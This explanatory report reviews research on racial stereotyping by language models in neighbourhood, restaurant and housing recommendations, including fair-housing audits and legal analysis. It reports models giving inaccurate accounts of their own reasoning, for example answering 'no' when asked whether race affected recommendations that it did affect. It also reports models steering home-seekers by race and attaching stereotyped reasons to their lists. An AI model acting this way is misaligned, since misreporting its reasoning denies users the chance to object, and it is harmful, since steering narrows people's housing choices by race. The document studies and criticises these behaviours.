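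The loss of variety was much more widespread, with nearly every model giving less varied answers than real members of the group on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three. Even if a model gives the diner an 8 for Hispanic customers nearly every time, Hispanic customers may still disagree about the diner. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choice more random, didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

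Two studies from 2026 tested persona prompts on newer models. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) used 23 open-weight models (models anyone can download) from families such as Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The researchers compared the models with 971 people who had rated how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were. They avoided the forced-choice problem by recording the probability a model gave to each of the five possible ratings.

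This study has the base rate that Wu and Wang lacked. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments 0.052 more offensive than the average for all raters. Telling chat-ready models to answer as a Black person raised their scores by 0.080, about one and a half times the real gap. This is amplification in the strict sense, but it is small, equivalent to a shift of a third of a step on the five-point scale instead of a fifth. When the models were told to answer as a woman, their scores rose by 0.039, although the real gap was only 0.003. For Asian raters, the models' politeness scores shifted in the wrong direction.

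Overall, the models' ratings were further from those of Black raters with the persona than without it. Agreement fell most for offensiveness, by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger models gained no more from persona prompts than smaller ones did. But the largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so the results may not extend to the strongest commercial models. None of the tasks involved places.

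*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that persona prompts often produced very similar answers for groups whose real answers differed substantially. The tasks included predicting how much people would like the look of a website. So persona prompts can hide differences between groups as well as exaggerate them. For a planner, a rating that misses a real barrier could be as harmful as one that indicates a barrier that doesn't exist.

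### Where the stereotypes may come from

Wu and Wang didn't investigate why their models answered as they did. The usual explanation is that models learn stereotypes from their training text. Kerche, Zook and Graham, in *The silicon gaze* (2026), divide this explanation into five kinds of bias. Between March and May 2025, they asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions that required a choice between two places, such as which of two countries was safer. They then ranked the places by how often the model chose them.

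| Bias | How it works | Example from the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Places with little English text online rank low | France came top for "artsy" people, and much of Africa came near the bottom |
| Pattern | Words that often occur together turn into a judgement | São Paulo ranked high among Brazilian states for being "smarter", and Amazonas, in the poorer and less white north, ranked low |
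| Averaging | Many different accounts shrink to the most popular one | Iran came top for poetry, probably because of the fame of poets like Rumi |
| Trope | A familiar cliché takes the place of evidence | In New York, London and Rio, whiter or richer neighbourhoods tended to rank higher for "more beautiful" people |
| Proxy | Something countable stands in for something that isn't | New England states ranked high for happiness and the Deep South low, much as they do for income and life expectancy |

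Trope bias is probably the most relevant to appeal estimates. The question "Where are people more beautiful?" has no factual answer, so when a model picks mostly white or rich neighbourhoods, it is probably drawing on an old prejudice. The other four biases can also affect a racial rating. With proxy bias, for instance, a model might use a restaurant's prices to guess whether Black customers feel welcome there.

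The five types offer possible explanations for the bias but don't prove what caused it. Kerche and colleagues describe the typology as interpretive, and they didn't check the rankings statistically against outside measures. The types overlap, and Iran's first place might reflect the quality of Persian poetry rather than bias. The forced choice again hides how close each decision was. In a University of Oxford (2026) announcement, Graham said that AI amplifies the biases in its data. The rankings show a hierarchy of places, but without a measure of the bias in the data, they can't show that the model amplified it.

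Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, had models rate locations around the world for the attractiveness, morality and intelligence of their residents. The ratings had a rank correlation of up to 0.70 with infant survival (1 would mean that both put places in exactly the same order). Infant survival is a good sign of how well off a place is, but it is not evidence of how moral its residents are.

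Researchers have directly compared source text about restaurants with a model's output. *Othering and Low Status Framing of Immigrant Cuisines in US Restaurant Reviews* (Luo, Gligorić and Jurafsky, 2023) analysed the adjectives in 2.1 million Yelp reviews, controlling for each restaurant's price and star rating and its neighbourhood's income and diversity. Reviewers were more likely to call Asian and Latin American restaurants "exotic" than American ones. They also wrote more about low cost and hygiene when reviewing these restaurants than when reviewing European ones. For Asian restaurants, these differences persisted even in the most expensive price brackets.

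Much of the writing about hygiene was praise. "Clean" was among the words most typical of Asian restaurant reviews, and Luo and colleagues argue that mentioning cleanliness at all suggests the reviewer had doubts about it. Reviews also used more language about authenticity where fewer Asian or Hispanic residents lived nearby. This suggests that outsiders write much of it, though Yelp doesn't publish reviewers' race.

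Luo and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 write 58,000 reviews of imaginary restaurants. The model also made Asian and Latin American restaurants sound more exotic than American ones, and it often used words such as "vibrant", "lively" and "festive" for Latin American restaurants. Unlike the human reviews, though, it used words like "dirty" slightly less for Asian restaurants than for European ones, and it made Asian restaurants sound no less luxurious. These results are good evidence that a model can repeat the slant of human reviews, but not that it exaggerates that slant. They also raise a problem for Fan and colleagues, who supply real reviews as evidence for the model to work from. A model could summarise those reviews accurately and still pass on the reviewers' prejudices.

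Property advertisements can distort a neighbourhood's reputation. Visokay, Bagley and colleagues (2025), in *Social Construction of Urban Space*, compared the locations of Chicago flats listed on Craigslist with the neighbourhoods named in the advertisements. Some advertisers described flats inside the official boundaries of Humboldt Park as being in nearby Wicker Park or Ukrainian Village. Many such claims are fair, because boundaries are often unclear. But some advertisers used the name of a desirable neighbourhood some distance away, which the researchers call "reputation laundering".

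A model trained on such advertisements could learn a distorted picture of a city's neighbourhoods. If landlords advertise their nicest flats under the name of a more fashionable neighbourhood, that name appears alongside the sunny rooms and new kitchens, and the neighbourhood where the flats are gets less of the praise. News reports of crime there may still use its real name. In a city as segregated as Chicago, the model could learn a racial stereotype even if no advertisement mentions race. This is plausible but unproven, since nobody has traced how a model describes a neighbourhood back to property listings in its training data.

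The stereotypes may come partly from the training that teaches models to follow requests, not only from the text they first learned from. Occhipinti and colleagues tested 11 of their models both before this training (base models) and after it (instruction-tuned models). Persona prompts brought the base models closer to every group's real ratings, but moved the instruction-tuned models further from those of Black and Asian raters and of women.

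The base models' improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because they began by rating comments as too offensive and almost any persona lowered their scores. *SPAGBias* (2026) tested six models for links between kinds of urban space and men or women, and also found bias at more than one stage of development. Asking both versions of the same model Wu and Wang's questions would help show how much of the gap between Black and white men comes from the original text and how much from the later training.

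## The case that matching places to identity serves users

Even if a language model had learned no stereotypes, its developers would still have to decide how it should answer someone who writes, "I'm Black and moving here with two kids." The model could ignore the user's race and recommend the same neighbourhoods it would recommend to anyone else. That list may suit some users much better than others, even though giving everyone the same one sounds fair. If it consists mostly of white neighbourhoods, a white family can use it as it stands, but a Black family has to work out for itself where its children wouldn't be the only Black pupils in their class. The family presumably mentioned race for a reason, and a friend who knew the city would take it into account.

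This argument assumes that many people want their own group around them, and that the standard list fits one group best. Decent evidence supports both assumptions, with some complications.

### What people look for in a place

Restaurant visits alone can't show that people care who the other customers are, because a Black customer may choose a mostly Black restaurant for its food. Couture, Dingel and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Preferences and Income Segregation*, addressed this problem by comparing branches of the same chain. Olive Garden branches serve the same food, so the menu is unlikely to explain why someone drives past the nearer one. Their phone-location records from 2018 and 2019 cover more than 14 million trips from home to a chain restaurant and back. They identified each person's race using data on the building where the phone spent the night, which is more precise than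 using a census-area average.

Black, Hispanic and white people would all travel about 2.1 km farther, a distance worth about $2 a trip, to reach a branch at the 95th percentile for share of same-race customers rather than one at the 5th. Asian people seemed to have a stronger preference, but few branches have many Asian customers, so that estimate is less certain. People in every group most wanted to avoid being heavily outnumbered, and once a fair number of customers shared their race, adding more made less difference. This supports recommending places with a fair number of Black customers to a Black user more strongly than it supports recommending places where nearly everyone is Black.

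Couture and colleagues use "preference" broadly enough to include picking a branch because friends go there, or because it is the only one a person has heard of. The pattern also appeared at big-box stores, where people are less likely to meet friends, so friendship probably doesn't explain all of it. Lack of knowledge is harder to rule out. This matters for a chatbot because someone who knows only one branch would gain from hearing about the others.

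People also tend to describe their ideal neighbourhood as a mix of groups that includes a substantial share of their own. Havekes, Bader and Krysan (2015), in *Realizing Racial and Ethnic Neighborhood Preferences?*, analysed interviews from 2004 and 2005 with 382 people in the Chicago area. Each person filled in a card of 15 houses to show the racial mix they would feel most comfortable with. On average, white respondents gave 46.5% of the houses to their own group, Black respondents 36.8% and Latino respondents 31.7%. *Who Goes There?* (2026), based on a national sample of about 2,200, similarly found that Americans prefer multi-ethnic neighbourhoods where their own group predominates or is at least equal in size to the others.

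Some respondents may have exaggerated how much they wanted diversity to seem tolerant. This is a bigger concern for white respondents in the Chicago interviews, who had looked for homes in areas that were 67.6% white on average. Black and Latino respondents had searched in areas close to their stated ideals.

Two other studies differ on how much a neighbourhood's racial mix matters to Black households. *Who We'll Live with* (2011), an experiment within a Houston survey, separated the effect of racial mix from those of crime, school quality and property values. Racial mix had little effect on how Black and Hispanic people rated a neighbourhood. The Chicago Fed's *Estimating the Impact of Neighborhood Racial and Ethnic Composition on Location Choice* (2024) instead inferred preferences from where households in 197 metropolitan areas lived. It found that the average Black household would pay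 3% more rent to raise the Black share of its neighbourhood by one percentage point.

The two results may be compatible. The rent estimate could include the value of shops and services that come with a larger Black population, and the Houston experiment didn't offer those. If so, some Black users may care more about a good barber or a particular church than about their neighbors' race, and a chatbot would do better to ask about such places.

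Preferences also include the wish to keep other groups away. The Chicago Fed study found that the average white household would pay 1% more rent to lower the Black share of its neighbourhood by one percentage point. *Distinguishing Causes of Neighborhood Racial Change* (Bayer, Casey and colleagues, 2025) found that both Black and white homeowners were more likely to move when a neighbour of a different race arrived next door than when one arrived slightly farther along the block. Someone who favours personalisation can reasonably say that wanting to live near one's own group is different from wanting to exclude others. But a model given only the words "I'm white" can't distinguish the two, and the same list of places could serve either wish.

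### What chatbots did with the user's race

Kantharuban and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to a user's race by sending seven models about 120,000 synthetic requests in February 2025. Half asked for universities and half for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. In the neighbourhood requests, an imaginary graduate starting a new job gave a budget and a usual means of transport and asked for five suggestions. Some requests stated the user's race, some hinted at it, and others did neither.

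The main measure is the mean share, which is the average percentage of the user's own group in the places recommended:

Mean share = (1/n) × Σ (residents of the user's group ÷ all residents)

Here n is the number of places, and the sum runs over all of them. If a Black user gets five neighbourhoods that are 60%, 50%, 25%, 10% and 5% Black, the mean share is 30%. Five neighbourhoods that are each 30% Black would have the same mean, so the measure shows how far a list leans towards a group, but not how much the places in it differ.

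The table gives the lowest and highest mean share among six of the models, next to the ideal that Havekes and colleagues found. It leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the paper's detailed neighbourhood figures for that model repeat its university figures, apparently by mistake.

| User's group | No sign of race | Dialect only | Associated activity or place | Race stated | Ideal in Chicago survey |
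|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 39–51% | 38–48% | 41–62% | 39–54% | 46.5% |
| Black | 7–13% | 9–13% | 17–31% | 20–50% | 36.8% |
| Hispanic | 26–35% | 29–36% | 33–45% | 43–53% | 31.7% |
| Asian | 11–14% | 10–14% | 14–21% | 14–30% | not measured |

When users said they were Black, the models recommended places where a much larger share of people were Black. For neighbourhoods recommended by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, the average share rose from 7% to 50%. For universities, it rose from 7–11% to 23–35% across all seven models.

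Hints had a smaller effect, and dialect alone changed little. The activities and places mattered, but they were unusually strong hints. The researchers chose them by asking each model what it most "uniquely and stereotypically" associated with each group, then removing any that overlapped. A real user's passing remark about a hobby would probably have less influence.

For Black users, the comparison with the survey is the best evidence for personalisation. When the models had no sign of the user's race, they recommended neighbourhoods with far fewer Black residents than Black respondents in Chicago said they wanted. Once race was stated, three of the six models came within three points of the respondents' ideal. For Hispanic users, the comparison counts against personalisation, because recommendations made with no sign of race were already close to the ideal and those made with race stated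 overshot it by at least 11 points.

The match is only rough. The survey covered one metropolitan area about two decades before the chatbot test, and its respondents filled in a card with 15 houses. Black respondents' ideal neighbourhoods also ranged from no Black households to only Black households, so even a list that fits the average will be wrong for many people.

White users got about the same mean share whether or not they stated their race. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that the models' default answers favour white users, since everyone else has to reveal more to get a list that fits them equally well. This may be partly because the imaginary user is a new graduate, and areas popular with new graduates could be whiter than the city as a whole.

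The result also depends on the answer format. The main test required structured data with brief explanations. When the researchers let the models reply in ordinary sentences, as a chatbot normally would, stating that the user was white did raise the white share, from 41% to 59% for GPT-4o and from 45% to 56% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In everyday use, then, the default answer may be less closely tailored to white users than the main result suggests. Black users still had more to gain by mentioning race, which raised the mean Black share from about 11% to 35% for GPT-4o.

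### Narrow lists and stereotyped reasons

A user who wants Black neighbours still wants a choice of neighbourhoods. The neighbourhoods Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black together contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents. Gemini 1.5 Pro's recommendations contained more than 50%. Every model's suggestions were less varied than the places where people of the user's race live.

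The lists were probably more repetitive because the researchers set the temperature to zero, whereas everyday chatbots usually allow more randomness. Llama 3.1 70B also gave white users narrow lists, but its answers varied least for Black users. If thousands of people follow the same few suggestions, the model could concentrate them in a handful of areas.

The explanations that came with the lists are also a problem. Kantharuban and colleagues looked for words that appeared unusually often in the explanations for one group. Even when dialect was the only hint of a user's group, "bus-accessible" was typical of answers to Black users and "car-accessible" of answers to Asian users, although users of every group had given the same range of transport needs. Answers to Hispanic users favoured "chef-friendly" areas, while answers to Asian users favoured "foodie-friendly" ones. When users stated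 their race, Black users were told more about "progressive" areas and Asian users about "traditional" ones.

A few of these words may accurately describe the places, and the method can pick up rare words by chance. The list for white users includes "dominoes-friendly", which is hard to see as a stereotype of any group. The transport words are more troubling because they concern needs the user had already stated. A Black user who drives to work isn't helped by a list of places chosen for their bus service.

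Finally, the researchers asked each model, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" and allowed only a yes or no answer. The models nearly always answered yes when a non-white user had stated their race, but at most 7.7% of the time when the user had only hinted at it.

The answer "no" was often misleading. The neighbourhoods GPT-4o suggested for Black users were 12.5% Black on average when there was no sign of race, and 15.9% in conversations where it later answered no. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 11.3% and 17.8%. The differences are modest but consistent, appearing in every model for non-white users. The model may not be lying deliberately, because it generates its account of an earlier answer in the same way as any other text and may have no reliable record of what influenced that answer. Either way, users can't object to a guess about their race if the chatbot tells them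 it made none.

### When treating everyone the same is the mistake

Training models to ignore race altogether could avoid these problems, but Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that it creates other errors. In one of their examples, Claude incorrectly responds that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. They reviewed 37 tests of fairness in language models and found that 32 rewarded identical treatment of groups. A model can get top marks on such tests without recognising differences that matter, an ability they call difference awareness.

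Whether a difference matters depends on the kind of question. Factual questions are about what the world is like, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation. Value-based questions are about what should happen, such as whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black managers. A model can answer factual questions by looking things up, but value-based answers depend on principles that people may dispute, and Wang and colleagues think a test's designers should state theirs openly. Many existing tests have a model complete a sentence like "The woman worked as..." without specifying whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

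Questions about race and neighbourhoods call for different kinds of answers. "Which parts of Chicago have a Black majority?" is factual, and a vague reply that every area is diverse would be wrong. "Should Black newcomers live near other Black people?" is a question of values, which census figures can't settle. "I'm Black, where should I live?" leaves open whether the user wants the areas where Black people already live, the areas with the best schools for the money, or something else.

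For questions left open in this way, Wang and colleagues point to translation software. Turkish has a pronoun that can mean "he" or "she", and Google Translate began offering both translations of sentences that use it instead of picking one. A chatbot could similarly offer one list that takes race into account and one that doesn't, or ask the user which they want.

Getting a model to recognise when race matters is harder. Wang and colleagues gave ten models from 2024 multiple-choice questions, half of which called for treating two groups differently. They used two scores:

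- Difference awareness is the proportion of those questions on which the model picks the right group.
- Contextual awareness falls when the model also picks a group on questions where it should treat both the same.

Suppose a model picks the right group on 600 of 1,000 questions that call for treating groups differently, and wrongly favours a group on 200 of 1,000 questions that don't. Its difference awareness is 600 ÷ 1,000, or 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ (600 + 200), or 0.75.

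GPT-4o scored at least 0.97 on older fairness tests but rarely reached 0.75 on either of these measures. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered their difference awareness, even on factual questions. A model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged difference awareness also led models to differentiate between groups when they shouldn't, which Wang and colleagues warn is unfair discrimination.

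Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had partial success in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* by having ten models judge whether group membership should matter before answering each question. This approach gave the highest difference awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. But that score doesn't penalise a model for treating groups differently when it shouldn't, and the models often got the first step wrong. Group membership should have mattered in exactly half the questions on each test, but GPT-5.6-Luna, released by OpenAI in 2026, judged that it mattered in 96.7% of the questions about representation in jobs and only 10.6% of those about cultural appropriation.

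That looks more like a rule for each topic than a judgement about each case. None of the questions asked for help choosing a place, but a similar habit would be a serious flaw in recommendations. A model with a fixed rule about whether race matters to housing would either match every Black user to Black neighbourhoods or give them all the standard list.

### When personalisation is defensible

Models are poor at judging when race should count, so the user is the better judge. Personalisation by race is easiest to defend when the user has asked for it and not just hinted, although US fair-housing law may restrict it even then. "I'd like to live near other Black families" is a clear request. "Keep in mind that I am Black" is less clear, since the user might only want to avoid hostile neighbours.

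The user also has to know that race affected the list. Otherwise, a Black user shown only majority-Black neighbourhoods may reasonably conclude that no others fit the budget, and never ask about them.

Users who ask for race to count should still see a full range of places, because race is a poor guide to what any one person wants. Couture and colleagues found that white people in the most heavily white third of neighbourhoods would travel five times as far for white company at a restaurant as those in the least white third. They also found that Black and white people with high incomes are about equally willing to travel for a well-off crowd. Mostly Black restaurants tend to have poorer customers, so Black customers more often have to choose between a Black crowd and a well-off one, and they lose that choice if their list is based on race alone.

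A wide list can also include places the user would like but doesn't know about. In the Chicago interviews, white respondents who knew white areas better than mixed ones were more likely to search in areas whiter than their ideal (55% against 33%), though the sample was small and the difference could be due to chance. Most respondents in all three groups already lived among more people of their own race than they said they wanted. A chatbot that matched them to their race would keep recommending the kind of neighbourhood they already lived in.

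## The case that recommending places by race is discrimination

Fair-housing groups object to recommending homes by race even when the model's information is accurate. If Kingsessing is as good for Black families as ChatGPT's answer to Delmelle claimed, a chatbot that suggests it to Black users and omits it for white users still leaves both groups with fewer options, and neither group learns what was left out. A Black family that would have chosen a mostly white suburb for its train line loses that option, even if most Black families would have preferred Kingsessing.

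The objection is to an adviser who chooses places for people based on their race and presents those places as if they were the whole market. The objection applies even if many people want neighbours of their own race, because they can ask for that or look for it themselves.

In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Los Angeles water and power department, which made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Court accepted the averages but reasoned that any particular woman might not live longer. Although the case concerned employment law, the same reasoning applies to a Black home-seeker who gets a list of places suited to the average Black home-seeker.

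Race-based lists can also perpetuate themselves. Past discrimination helped determine where Black people live now, so a list based on current residential patterns reproduces some of its effects. If enough users follow the list, the next census will show much the same patterns, which will make the list seem accurate.

### What counts as steering

The Fair Housing Act of 1968, in its main section on sales and rentals (42 U.S.C. 3604), makes it illegal to refuse someone a home, or "otherwise make unavailable or deny" it, because of race. The section also bans statements about a sale or rental that indicate a racial preference. It doesn't mention steering, but courts treat steering as a way of making homes unavailable, because buyers can't choose a home they never hear about.

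A regulation from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Act, bars anyone from restricting a home-seeker's choices because of race, by word or conduct, in a way that tends to perpetuate segregation or discourages the person from choosing a neighbourhood (24 CFR 100.70). HUD's examples include exaggerating an area's drawbacks, leaving out its good points, and telling buyers that they wouldn't be comfortable with the residents because of race. An agent who tells a buyer this breaks the rule even though the agent may well be right.

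An agent can do any of these things with words alone, so a chatbot can do them too. Human agents often steer people through what they say. *Racial steering in urban housing markets*, a review of 36 audits from 1974 to 1987, found that selective commentary was at least as common as showing people different homes.

### Different treatment and unequal effects

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but harms one group more than others without sufficient justification.

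If a listing site's chatbot recommends a street to everyone except users who say they are Black, that is disparate treatment. Suppose instead that the chatbot ignores the user's race and ranks every street by a safety score that is lower for Black neighbourhoods than their crime figures warrant. Everyone gets the same list, so users are not treated differently. But Black owners who want to sell may get fewer enquiries, which could support a claim of disparate impact.

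Disparate treatment requires intent, but not malice. An agent who sends Black clients to Black neighbourhoods, sincerely believing they will be happier there, is still choosing by race. Disparate impact is useful for challenging software whose makers never decided anything about Tamsin Street, because it requires no intent. Samad and colleagues point out that the two often occur together, because a system can use race or a close substitute for it and also have unequal effects.

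### What steering by agents costs buyers

HUD has run four large series of paired tests, in 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012. In the 2012 tests, both testers in each pair asked about the same advertised home. The researchers assigned the testers their preferences, so a difference in the homes they saw can't come from Black and white buyers wanting different things.

Christensen and Timmins (2018), in *Sorting or Steering*, linked the homes that agents recommended in the 2012 tests to neighbourhood data from 28 cities. Agents showed white and minority testers about the same number of homes, but the homes they recommended to minority testers were in areas with higher poverty, lower-rated schools and fewer college-educated families. Those homes also had more Superfund sites (places contaminated with hazardous waste) nearby. Agents also recommended homes in areas with more assaults to Black testers,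 but not to Hispanic or Asian testers.

Agents were less likely to recommend homes in white neighbourhoods to minority testers, as the usual account of steering predicts. But the neighbourhoods' racial make-up didn't explain the differences in pollution. So an audit that records only the racial mix of the recommended areas can miss part of the harm.

Agents also gave less weight to what Black buyers seemed to want. The testers showed their preferences through the home they first asked about, and steering was often stronger for Black buyers who asked about expensive homes or homes in white neighbourhoods. This weakens the defence of steering as good service, because it left some buyers further from what they had asked for.

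These results are limited because testers know the purpose of the test, which may influence how they behave, and because no two people are identical apart from race. The tests also cover only the first contact with an agent. A real buyer may search for months, during which the disadvantage could shrink or grow.

### The first audit of a chatbot

Paired tests of a language model avoid some of these problems and cost little to repeat. In *Racial Steering by Large Language Models*, Liu, So and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-4 a total of 168,000 requests about renting or buying a home. The requests covered the ten largest US cities where racial and ethnic minorities together make up most of the population, and varied the home-seeker's race, gender, sexuality, family status and source of income.

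GPT-4 tended to send Black and white home-seekers to areas where their own race was the majority, especially in the more segregated cities. Its answers to people who didn't state their race resembled its answers to white people, a pattern Liu and colleagues call default whiteness. *ChatGPT Gives Home Buyers Racially Biased Advice, MIT Study Uncovers* (Keenan, 2024) describes an earlier version of the study with 1,152 requests, in which a Black woman moving to New York got mostly Black, lower-income neighbourhoods, while white people got wealthier, mostly white ones.

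Liu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 steered minority home-seekers towards areas with a lower opportunity index, a score built from census figures. Samad and colleagues later used the same seven measures:

Opportunity index = z(income) + z(rent) + z(home ownership) − z(poverty) − z(unemployment) − z(public assistance) − z(single motherhood)

Each z is the number of standard deviations (a measure of spread) by which an area differs from the average. If the average poverty rate is 18% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, an area with 26% poverty has a z of 1 and loses one point from its total. In Chicago, the totals range from −11.6 to 8.55.

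The index measures an area's prosperity reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to whether the area suits a particular family. It leaves out schools, crime, parks and commuting time. High rent raises the score, although a tenant would normally consider it a drawback. A larger share of single mothers lowers the score, although a single mother might like having neighbours in the same position. So a lower-scoring recommendation isn't necessarily worse for the person who gets it. Christensen and Timmins have stronger evidence of harm because they looked directly at schools, assaults and pollution.

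### Seven models in four cities

Liu and colleagues tested only GPT-4, and their requests focused on who the home-seeker was. Human testers also tell an agent what kind of home they want. Samad and colleagues therefore tested seven models on housing requests in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York, with and without that information. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, Grok 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large.

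Each prompt told the model to act as an estate agent and recommend five ZIP codes (US postal areas) to a buyer from out of state. The baseline prompt described the buyer only as Black, Hispanic or white, or didn't mention race. Other prompts added one of four sets of preferences:

- a family home with a garage and a yard
- a single-level home within budget and a 30-minute commute
- a quiet area with good schools, parks, safety and a sense of community
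- a lively, walkable area with public transport and nightlife

The audit ran every combination 20 times and added a set of prompts that had the model infer the buyer's priorities, for a total of 20,160 answers.

To measure steering, Samad and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from 1 for two identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones. Suppose a model answers a Black buyer's request 20 times, naming five ZIP codes each time, and its 100 suggestions all fall in six ZIP codes:

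| ZIP code | Black residents | Times suggested | Rank by residents | Rank by suggestions | Difference squared (d²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 19 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 60% | 20 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 40% | 18 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 25% | 15 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 10% | 16 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 5% | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

With n ZIP codes and no ties, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − (6 × Σd²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) ÷ (6 × 35) = 0.89

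That is a very high correlation, but the steering in this example is mild. The suggested areas are 40% Black on average, compared with 37% if the model had suggested all six equally often. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the ZIP codes, so it measures how consistently suggestions rise with the Black share of residents, not how much they rise.

The highest correlation in the audit was 0.90, for Mistral's baseline suggestions to Black buyers in Los Angeles. Its p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that strong if there were no real link, was 0.002. Together, these figures imply a comparison of only about eight ZIP codes, far fewer than Los Angeles has, so the calculation seems to leave out ZIP codes that a model never suggested.

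Measuring steering by correlation could hide the most extreme cases. If a model gave every Black buyer the same five mostly Black ZIP codes, it would recommend all five equally often, and no correlation could be calculated. Samad and colleagues found that some of Gemini's suggestions to white buyers varied too little to give a result.

### What changed when buyers stated preferences

The next table counts the statistically significant correlations between how often a model suggested a ZIP code and the share of residents there who belonged to the buyer's group. With seven models and four cities, each group has up to 28 correlations per type of prompt.

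| Buyer's group | Baseline: towards own group | Baseline: away from own group | With preferences: towards | With preferences: away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Hispanic | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| White | 6 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 1 | 17 | 8 |

Chance alone would produce about four significant results among 84 correlations, so the 18 at baseline are probably not all due to chance. But most combinations showed no significant correlation, and no model steered consistently in every city.

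Adding preferences raised the number of correlations from 18 to 25, which Samad and colleagues take as a sign that models interpret the same preference differently depending on the buyer's race. But the number of correlations towards the buyer's own group stayed at 17, so the whole increase came from correlations in the other direction, mostly for Hispanic buyers. In New York, Grok's recommendations for these buyers went from favouring Hispanic areas (a correlation of 0.40) to avoiding them (−0.41).

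The preference prompts also produced four times as many answers, because there were four sets of preferences. More answers tend to include more ZIP codes, which makes it easier for a weak correlation to reach significance. The weakest significant correlation had a size of 0.37 at baseline and 0.24 with preferences, so some of the rise may come from the extra data.

The table also can't show whether a model treated buyers differently. If a model recommends mostly white areas to everybody, the white buyer's result will look like steering even though the buyer's race made no difference. Proving disparate treatment requires comparing what the model suggests to buyers of different races.

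Samad and colleagues made that comparison on maps of Chicago, for families that wanted good schools, parks, safety and a sense of community. GPT-4o and Claude recommended majority-Black ZIP codes on the South Side to the Black family, often ones with a low opportunity index. They recommended mainly the North Side, where the index was generally higher, to the white and Hispanic families and the family whose race was unstated. This is the audit's clearest evidence of steering, because the families had asked for the same things.

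The buyers' requests also weaken the defence that the models were giving Black buyers what they wanted, since none of the buyers had asked for neighbours of their own race. The model might have interpreted the Black family's request for "a strong sense of community" as a request for a Black community, but the family had also asked for good schools and safety and hadn't suggested that these mattered less.

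The prompt that stressed budget and commuting time produced little steering except in Houston, plausibly because a request for a 30-minute drive is less open to interpretation than a request for "community". Agents and listing sites might therefore learn more from testing vague requests than precise ones.

### Why Houston was different

In Houston, Claude steered Black buyers towards Black areas when they hadn't stated any preferences. Once buyers stated preferences, no model steered Black buyers towards Black areas, and Llama and Grok steered them away from those areas. Three models also steered Hispanic buyers away from Hispanic areas, and four steered white buyers towards white areas.

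Samad and colleagues suggest that rapid gentrification may have weakened the link between race and place in what the models learned about Houston, but they didn't test this. The models may instead have associated the requested homes with whiter suburbs, regardless of the buyer's race.

The legal significance of Houston depends on which explanation is right. An agent who directs buyers away from Black neighbourhoods because the buyers are Black is steering, as is one who directs them towards those neighbourhoods for the same reason. An agent who recommends the same whiter suburbs to everyone isn't treating anyone differently, although the practice might still have a disparate impact.

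Houston also shows that results from one city may not hold in another. A developer who tested only in Houston might have concluded that the models didn't steer Black families to Black neighbourhoods, and then released a product that did so in Chicago.

### How far the results apply

The models in the audit are now old, although the tests are fairly recent. A project poster from the National Fair Housing Alliance (2025), a civil-rights organisation that employs all four researchers, describes the data as still being generated. Newer models, or chatbots that can search current listings, may behave differently. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) found almost no racial differences when newer models chose from fixed lists of New York homes, but Lo doesn't extend this result to open-ended search.

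ZIP codes are also a coarse measure. One can include both a poor, mostly Black neighbourhood and a richer, mixed one.

The audit's prompts also stated the buyer's race, whereas an agent sees or hears a human tester's race without being told. People usually mention details they think are relevant, so a model given the phrase "a Black homebuyer" may treat race as part of the request. The audit is therefore good evidence about requests that state the buyer's race, but weaker evidence about requests that only hint at it. It also didn't test Asian buyers.

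### Where the law is unclear

An estate agent who uses a chatbot remains responsible for the result, including any list they forward that steers clients by race. According to SmarterArticles' *Rental Chatbots Get It Wrong* (2026), California's Department of Real Estate has warned licence-holders that they are responsible for information AI produces.

It is less clear whether the company that makes a general chatbot is liable when someone looking for a home uses it directly. The Fair Housing Act covers more than real estate agents, and its ban on discriminatory statements can apply to publishers that have no home to sell. The company could still argue that it made no home unavailable because the user was free to look elsewhere, but that argument doesn't excuse human agents, whose clients have the same freedom.

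The company might also invoke Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The law helped the classified-advertising site Craigslist defeat a fair-housing suit in 2008. How far it protects chatbot companies is unsettled, but it may protect them less because a chatbot composes its own answers instead of passing on other people's advertisements.

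Intent is a further difficulty. If ChatGPT changes its list when a user mentions being Black, race has affected the result, but no employee chose that result. A court could treat the different lists as disparate treatment by the company that offers the service, or require evidence that someone at the company knew about the problem and did nothing. Audits such as Liu and colleagues' may help provide that evidence, since a company that has read one can't easily claim it didn't know.

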